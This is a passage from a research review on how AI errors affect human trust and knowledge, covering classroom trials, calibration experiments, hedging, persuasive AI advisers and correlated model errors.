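AI can also affect students who never use it. In another Turkish trial, researchers gave a random group of teachers a chatbot for planning lessons and writing materials. Their students became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the chatbot. Exam marks did not change on average, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers mostly accepted the chatbot's materials with little revision. Any errors in them would have reached students with a teacher's authority behind them, but the review does not report whether this happened.

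Walker and colleagues' review gives no error rates for the tools in these trials, so the trials add little to the evidence on false beliefs. In one British trial, unlike the others, human tutors read every message from Google's AI tutor before the student saw it. Among the 165 students, those with the AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors. A school could protect its students from errors in this way, but it would still have to pay the tutors. The review also found no evidence on whether gains from AI last long. The follow-up tests that found gains still present took place within about a week.

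### Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 New York City's public schools announced a ban on generative AI for students up to the eighth grade during the new school year. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the total. Los Angeles announced restrictions the same week. According to Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, these mainly apply to district-owned devices, while New York still allows closely controlled trials in high schools.

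Both districts had previously blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, but by the following August they were moving towards allowing it, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

The experiments are only partly relevant to these policies. They give some support to the worry Klein reports that students rely too much on technology. But the strongest evidence of harm comes from high-school and university students, while New York's ban covers younger children. The large American trial in grades 6 to 8 found no overall gain or loss, and the trial in Sierra Leone found a gain in grades 7 and 8. Hardly any of the evidence concerns primary schools, and no study in the review tested a ban.

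The restrictions also fit poorly with where the harm seems to arise. Copying is easiest when nobody is watching, and students can still use any assistant on their own devices at home. A ban in class rules out the kind of use that worked in Sierra Leone, where teachers set the goals and led the discussion. In the Turkish experiment, the plain chatbot raised the practice marks that counted towards students' grades by nearly half, so copying helped them until the exam. Schools could reduce this reward without banning anything by giving less weight to homework marks and more to supervised work.

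## How much people think a model knows: experiments on confidence

Anyone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject has to judge the answer largely by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than the readers' estimates did. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

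### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence (70–80%, 80–90% and so on) and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

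Suppose a reader is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. All 100 answers fall into one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The reader above scores 0.5 because they gave every answer the same confidence.

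Here are four readers of the same 100 answers:

| Reader's confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 60% in every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% in 50 answers (45 right), 30% in the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 100% in the first 50, 40% in the other 50 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The second reader is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 40 answers to distrust, whereas the fourth would know which answers to check first, despite being ten points too confident in all of them.

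### What the participants saw

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to 336 trivia questions.

For the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues read the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and scaled them to add up to one. If the model chose C with a probability of 0.46, its internal confidence was 46%. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Participants did not see these confidence scores.

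In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Participants who had multiple-choice questions then gave their own answers.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers in which the researchers had varied the stated certainty and the length of the explanation. The certainty was worded as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing, which left only a sentence of about nine words with the answer and the level of certainty.

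The models wrote these explanations to the researchers' instructions, and some were odd. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is velocity, but when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to be unsure of this, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

### The size of the two gaps

Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between readers' confidence and the model's internal confidence, and they measure it by comparing the ECE of each. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. The "matched" columns show results when the wording fitted the model's internal confidence.

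| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers | ECE: readers, matched | AUC: model | AUC: readers | AUC: readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The calibration gap was 0.16 and 0.14 for the multiple-choice questions but only 0.02 for the trivia.

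The calibration gap also depends on which questions people saw. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so an unusually large number were hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who knew roughly how accurate such models usually are would therefore have looked overconfident here. The discrimination gap is the more solid finding because the choice of questions doesn't explain it in this way.

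Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word sentences. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at judging the answers.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models explain their answers so confidently. Preference training may reward persuasive explanations, or a model that has committed to an answer may then write whatever best fits it. The second idea is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own.

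### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The proposed remedy is to match the model's wording to its internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant writing "I am not sure" when confidence was below 65%, "I am somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "I am sure" when it was above 75%.

This rule narrowed the discrimination gap by between a third and two thirds. It cut the calibration gap by about half for PaLM 2 and by more for the other two models. With GPT-4o mini, readers ended up better calibrated than the model.

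However, nobody in the experiment used an assistant that followed the rule. Each question appeared with every wording about equally often, whatever the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match it. UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, wrongly says the wording was linked to the model's internal confidence during the experiment.

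The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the rule look better than it is. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 and the ECE averaged 0.203 across all the thresholds they tried, still better than with ordinary explanations. A separate experiment with 81 people, which reworded the explanations differently, had similar results to the main one.

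Judging the model more accurately did not help participants give better answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was close to the model's with or without matched wording. Most could not have worked out the right answer even if they had known the model's was doubtful.

### Confidence in newer models

All three models are now several generations old. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 newer models 200 questions and had them state their confidence. Two scored better than the human tester on a measure that penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

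*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models usually estimate their chances of being correct better after answering than before. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUC of 0.50 before answering, which is no better than chance, and 0.79 afterwards.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence does not help predict whether its answer is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence either had no useful connection with accuracy or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so a high figure mainly reflected which model had answered.

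These tests measured models, not their readers, so the size of the two gaps for current models is unknown. The calibration gap could have reversed. A reader who expects an assistant to be right 80% of the time is overconfident if it is right 60% of the time and underconfident if it is right 95%.

It is also unclear how to apply such measures to longer texts. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the ECE misses many of today's calibration failures, such as an agent's poor choices about when to act and when to check. A literature review is also hard to assess because it may contain dozens of claims that deserve different levels of confidence.

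### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) examined which features of an answer lead people to accept it. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

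| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

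Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less likely to ask further questions. When a wrong answer came on its own, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

People agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones when the answers came with sources, although 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When people opened a link under a wrong answer, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they did not open one. Part of that difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links.

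The sources in this experiment were real and mostly relevant. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so an invented reference, or a real one that does not support the claim, could easily increase overreliance rather than reduce it.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (70% agreed, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent). In one case, Theta's population figures contradicted its answer about how many South Americans live in Brazil. Only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the effect. Readers would also lose this clue if a model wrote more consistently but was wrong just as often.

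### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

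| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support this only weakly. They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest when people saw no explanation. Seeing the full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones.

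Showing arguments on both sides gave the best result for wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The idea is worth testing on more people, particularly as generating both arguments takes little extra compute.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to where the explanations came from. A different model wrote the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, yet participants found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than they did the AI's own reasoning (83% of the time, compared with 57%).

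*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-written explanations help with decisions about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 standing in for human judges. In one task, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the data behind the forecast, and 39.2% when they also had a plain-language explanation. Explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and they made the models worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data. These results still need to be confirmed with human readers.

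### Trust in research summaries

The experiments so far concern short answers to questions. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) instead studied research abstracts, with 69 readers who had some expertise in machine learning. Each abstract had three versions: the authors' original, a version of it edited by a model, and one the model wrote from the rest of the paper. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old.

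Readers who had to guess the origin of an abstract were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as if they had picked one of the three options at random. They recognised 3 of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model and took 20 to be purely human work.

The next table gives the average trust in each version, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Version | Origin hidden | Origin disclosed |
|---|---|---|
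| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Akpinar and colleagues report that readers rated the edited abstracts most favourably, but trusted them most only when they knew the abstracts' origin. When readers did not know it, the edited version scored lowest on trust, although none of the three trust scores in this condition differed reliably from neutral. Disclosure seems to have raised trust in the versions with a human author and barely changed trust in the model's own version.

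The researchers did not compare the ratings with how faithful each abstract was to its paper, so the ratings don't show whether the trust was deserved. But the readers had relevant expertise and still could not identify which abstracts the model had written, so people who plan to read AI-written summaries more carefully will often not know which summaries those are.

### What honest uncertainty would require

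Readers rely less on answers that express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise.

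An earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite tested whether an AI's expressions of doubt also improve people's answers. In 2023, 404 Americans answered eight medical questions, most of them with help from an AI search assistant that was wrong half the time. Those using the assistant got 64% right when it expressed no doubt and 73% right when some of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". With impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but", they got 68% right, which was not reliably better than with no expressed doubt. People without the assistant got 74% right, so the first-person hedges only brought its users back to about the accuracy they would have had without it.

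Matched wording had not made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more accurate. The results probably differ because people in the medical experiment could search the web, and expressions of doubt are more useful to readers who can check other sources. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

A model's confidence also needs to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, which is what AUC measures (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that models' AUC on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the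 75 it gets right in every 100 questions. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of them.

Yona and colleagues therefore want models to hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. The hedge should reflect whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. A developer can test this without knowing the correct answer, which makes the goal more achievable than eliminating errors. Training models to do this is still hard, because a fixed set of example hedges goes out of date as the model learns, and the model may then hedge answers it now gives consistently.

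Hedging would not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as a false association learned from thousands of texts. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes". They also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. Under that definition, a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by adding hedges, without making any answer more accurate. A hedge also helps only people who read it, and a student or another model summarising the answer may leave it out.

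Developers would also have to accept a product that sounds less assured. Yona and colleagues say that companies are often unwilling to give up right answers to avoid wrong ones, and they discuss the objection that users prefer decisive assistants. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the assistant from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges did not lower it, but they did less to prevent errors. Yona and colleagues suggest marking only the doubtful part of a long answer, such as one date or one line of code, which might annoy users less.

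### The cost of too little trust

Hedging a correct answer can make people more likely to get the question wrong. In the medical experiment, when the assistant was correct, people who saw impersonal hedges got 95% of the questions right if it did not hedge and 83% if it did. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time. The model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done slightly better to accept its answers.

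Suppose that an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and that it hedges 30 of them, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Its hedging then predicts errors with an AUC of 0.78, well within the usual range. A reader who rejects every hedged answer avoids 8 errors but loses 22 right answers. Looking up the hedged answers instead, at five minutes each, takes two and a half hours and lets the reader keep those 22 while missing only 2 errors. Checking all 100 would take more than eight hours.

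## Whether people stop trusting an assistant that keeps being wrong

The readers in those experiments judged answers one at a time. A regular user sees the same assistant succeed and fail many times, and might learn how far to rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants learned to rely less on a bad adviser than on a good one, but only when the researchers showed them the right answer after each conversation.

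### Four experiments with an adviser

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% (a guess) to 100%. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say on which day it is half as big as it will be on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting.

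Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each question, and answered them again. The adviser was usually an OpenAI model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed one twice, and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

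| Experiment and adviser | Average confidence beforehand | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: fixed hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: fixed hint | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
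| 4: another person | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the right answer after every conversation. They had felt very unsure about the fifth question, so some would have changed their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues assume that a person who is guessing switches answers half the time and a person who is certain never does, which gives a chance rate of about 40% here. Students whose adviser had been wrong all four times before still switched 61% of the time.

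The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. The adviser's record now made no difference.

The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. For the fifth question, the researchers used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. They also assigned feedback at random, because the first two experiments had taken place at different times. Without feedback, the AI still talked students out of their correct answer 44% of the time on average. About half the students saw only a fixed hint, "The correct answer is", followed by the adviser's choice.

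The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, and all got feedback. The adviser's last answer was right about half the time.

### How trust rose and fell

In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the AI had any track record, people switched to its answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in models "appears to start high" and that people lose it rather than gain it.

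The results suggest that feedback can also increase trust in an assistant. In the third experiment, students switched to a previously helpful AI's answer 38% of the time without feedback and 67% with it. For an unhelpful AI, feedback lowered the rate by about as much, from 48% to 21%. Since the last piece of advice was always wrong, the extra trust led more students to abandon a correct answer. Feedback helps people judge an assistant's record, but a good record can make them more likely to accept its next error.

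The 21% switching rate is the only result for AI conversations that was not significantly above chance, though it was still higher than the 2.8% or so expected by chance. In a group of roughly 50, about ten students switched, where chance would predict one or two. Reliance fell this far only when students had felt nearly certain of their own answer and had also seen the AI fail four times.

Students did notice some falsehoods without help. During the early conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback accepted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was right and disagreed with them, but only 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet they did not become more sceptical of the AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the AI was unreliable.

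Confidence gives people limited protection against an AI that argues for something false. Across the four experiments, when participants were 90% confident in their answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than against it, but the difference was about 1 point when they were 50% confident. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated their own expertise highly were no harder to persuade.

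### What the human advisers add

Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, who knew little about the questions and had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. Their messages were a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

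The result shows that a leading model is more persuasive than an untrained stranger given the same job, but not that people would trust it more than a doctor, a teacher or a librarian. It also does not show that people prefer advice labelled as coming from AI, because the researchers did not tell participants who was advising them. Most people who talked to the AI recognised it, but those who talked to a person could not tell whether it was a person or an AI.

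A good record also raised trust in the AI much more than trust in the human advisers. Perhaps the humans' weak explanations undermined trust in them even when feedback had proved them right. But every participant got feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also keep trusting a human adviser who was always wrong if nobody told them about the errors.

With feedback, students followed fixed hints more often when the hints had previously been helpful than when they had been unhelpful, much as they did with the AI. So a track record seems to matter even without rapport. Conversation made the advice more persuasive overall.

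### Work without an answer key

In the first experiment, students got feedback as soon as they answered. But a researcher who cites an invented article may never hear about it, since publishers had left nearly all the affected papers uncorrected when the *Lancet* team did its audit. The US health department learned about its missing articles from opposing lawyers, weeks after publishing its grant notices. A student may get a poor exam mark months later without finding out which of an assistant's explanations was wrong.

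Much work in research, teaching and policy therefore seems closest to the conditions without feedback. The second experiment resembles a student or official asking about an unfamiliar subject, and the third resembles an expert asking about a familiar one. Nobody in the experiments did such work, so this is an inference from their design. The unhelpful adviser is also unlike a current assistant, which is usually right. A more realistic worry is that people without feedback won't notice when an assistant is much less reliable on one subject than on another.

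Programmers and mathematicians often work in conditions closer to those of the first experiment, because faulty code may fail when they run it and a proof checker rejects an invalid proof.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people more freedom to ignore the AI. Participants answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

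Each puzzle came with an optional assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Shaw and Nave call adopting the assistant's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

In the first of the three studies, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those with the assistant opened it for just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In the third study, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, including those for which people didn't open the assistant.

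| Study | No AI | AI would give the right answer | AI would give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the assistant raised confidence more than accuracy. In the first study, people with it were 77% confident on average, and people without it were 65% confident. Their average accuracy was only about 5 points higher with the assistant, because losses from its wrong answers offset most of the gains from its right ones. Confidence did not fall reliably among those who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

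Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong AI answers that people overrode from 20% to 42%. But the gap in accuracy between puzzles with right and wrong AI answers barely narrowed, from 38 points to 36, because people also did better when the assistant was right. They did better without AI too, so part of the improvement probably came from greater effort. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their study cannot show what either would do alone.

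In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without AI, but the assistant's correct answers made up for much of the loss among people who used it often.

"Surrender" is a strong word for what Shaw and Nave measured. They count every case where somebody consults the assistant and submits its wrong answer. People did this 73% of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong. But people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong in the first study, and many presumably fell for the same tempting answers. So some of the people counted as surrendering would have made the mistake alone, and others may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The 14-point drop in accuracy in the first study is better evidence that the assistant misled people. Shaw and Nave also accept that it can be reasonable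 to rely on a system that usually does better than you.

### Would higher stakes or ordinary errors change the result?

All these experiments used short questions with one right answer, and participants finished them in a single session. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and a puzzle about sourdough matters little to most people. Someone checking a drug dose would probably take more care. Shaw and Nave's results are consistent with that, but the rewards they offered were small and came with feedback.

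*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants asked for AI advice less often and answered more questions correctly when money was at stake. Even then, people with access to AI almost never answered "I don't know". Higher stakes may therefore reduce overreliance without making people as willing to admit uncertainty as they would be without AI.

The advice was also deliberately wrong, and Jones and colleagues told their model never to change its position. An ordinary assistant might back down when a user objects. GPT-4.5 sometimes backed down despite its instructions, most often on the sourdough question, where it abandoned the false answer in 54% of conversations. When a model backed down, it persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 71% when it did not. This suggests that the experiments overstate how persuasive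 ordinary errors are, at least for users who argue back.

Puzzles could also make the problem look smaller than it is, because a participant can work out the sourdough answer just by thinking about it but can't determine that way whether a cited study exists.

### Trust outside the laboratory

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online about their everyday use of LLMs, with mostly open questions. The participants lived mainly in Germany and Switzerland, and 187 of them used LLMs. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large loss.

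About 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it less when accuracy mattered. About 38% said they always checked answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never.

The survey answers suggest more care than people showed in the experiments, but people may not check as often as they say. Some participants claimed to check everything and also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Others seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. The survey also reached only people who had noticed errors or could be told about them. People cannot adjust to errors they never notice, and Ryser and colleagues found that 14% did not know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

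Programmers provide better evidence that experience can reduce trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students learning to use GitHub's Copilot. After their first lecture using it, 49% trusted it more and 17% less, but drops in trust became more common after longer use.

Working programmers also report less trust in AI tools. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled more than 49,000 developers for *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that trust in the tools' accuracy had fallen from 40% to 29%, although another figure from the same survey puts it at 33%. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* adds that 20% of the most experienced developers "highly" distrusted the tools. These results fit the experiments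 with feedback, since programmers often find out quickly when code is wrong.

Trust can also grow with use. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a model's help. With each exchange, their trust in the model rose by about 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, and their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they knew it was imperfect. Their growing trust may be sensible if the system was usually right.

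Polls of the American public show no clear decline in trust. In April 2025, 22% told Quinnipiac University (2025) that they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Quinnipiac University (2026) put the figure at 21% in March 2026, when the share who had never used AI tools had fallen from 33% to 27%. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, reported in September that confidence in AI-generated information had improved. Laughlin (2026) found in *AI Trust Report 2026* that trust in the AI industry had slipped since October 2025 while use kept rising, but people can still believe a chatbot when they distrust the company that makes it.

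People's stated distrust of an assistant is also weak evidence that they use it cautiously. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students with the unhelpful adviser followed its advice 61% of the time. When then asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

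## Whether many small errors add up

The evidence so far concerns errors in particular texts and their effects on particular readers. A broader argument is that widespread use of a few models harms collective knowledge more than the same number of human errors would. It has four premises:

1. Many people rely on the same few models.
2. These models err in the same direction.
3. Readers do not correct the errors.
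4. The results feed later work, including the training of later models.

Nobody has tested the whole argument at once, so each premise has to be judged on its own evidence.

### Why shared errors are worse

Suppose 100 articles answer the same question, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the authors err independently, about five articles will be wrong, and readers who compare several can see that they disagree. If all 100 authors copied their answer from one assistant, there is a 95% chance that every article is right and a 5% chance that every article is wrong. The expected number of wrong articles is five in both cases, but in the second, readers can't find the error by comparing articles.

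The same is true of numerical estimates. Suppose that *n* sources are equally reliable, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two correlate at *r*. To get the variance of their average, add *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², then divide by *n*²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

The table gives the part in brackets, which is the share of a single source's variance that remains after averaging.

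| Number of sources | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.370 | 0.793 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.772 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.301 | 0.770 |

If the errors in different sources have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 100 sources is only about as accurate as averaging three independent ones, and another 900 add almost nothing. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the sources share, so if every summary overstates a drug's benefit by 10%, their average does too.

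People's errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A hundred people are equivalent to about nine independent sources at a correlation of 0.1, and to about three at 0.3. The argument therefore holds only if models share errors more than people already do.

A developer can also fix a shared error for every user at once by correcting the model. But somebody has to notice the error first, and the correction does not reach text already published. Sixteen papers cited "AugMix" under a wrong title because of one faulty button, and repairing the button would not correct those papers.

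### Many users, few models

Scientific vocabulary gives some direct evidence that many authors use the same few models. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common English words through 2.5 million papers in five disciplines. After 2022, 796 of the words became significantly more frequent, including "underscore" and "establish", while 199 plainer ones such as "good" declined. "Delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The fall could reflect changes in the models, authors' embarrassment about the word, or both.

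Bekkerman and colleagues found that little else changed, and most trends in the structure and terminology of papers continued from before 2023. Shared wording also doesn't show that authors took their claims from a model. Someone who asks an assistant to polish a paragraph about their own experiment may pick up the word "underscore" without picking up any factual errors. The first premise is therefore well supported for style and less so for content, although the rise in invented references shows that some content from models also ends up in papers.

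### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, so using several protects people less than it would if the models erred independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

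Some of the shared errors may come from the questions. People, like models, choose some wrong options more often than others, and the researchers had no human results for comparison. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will also count as sharing an error.

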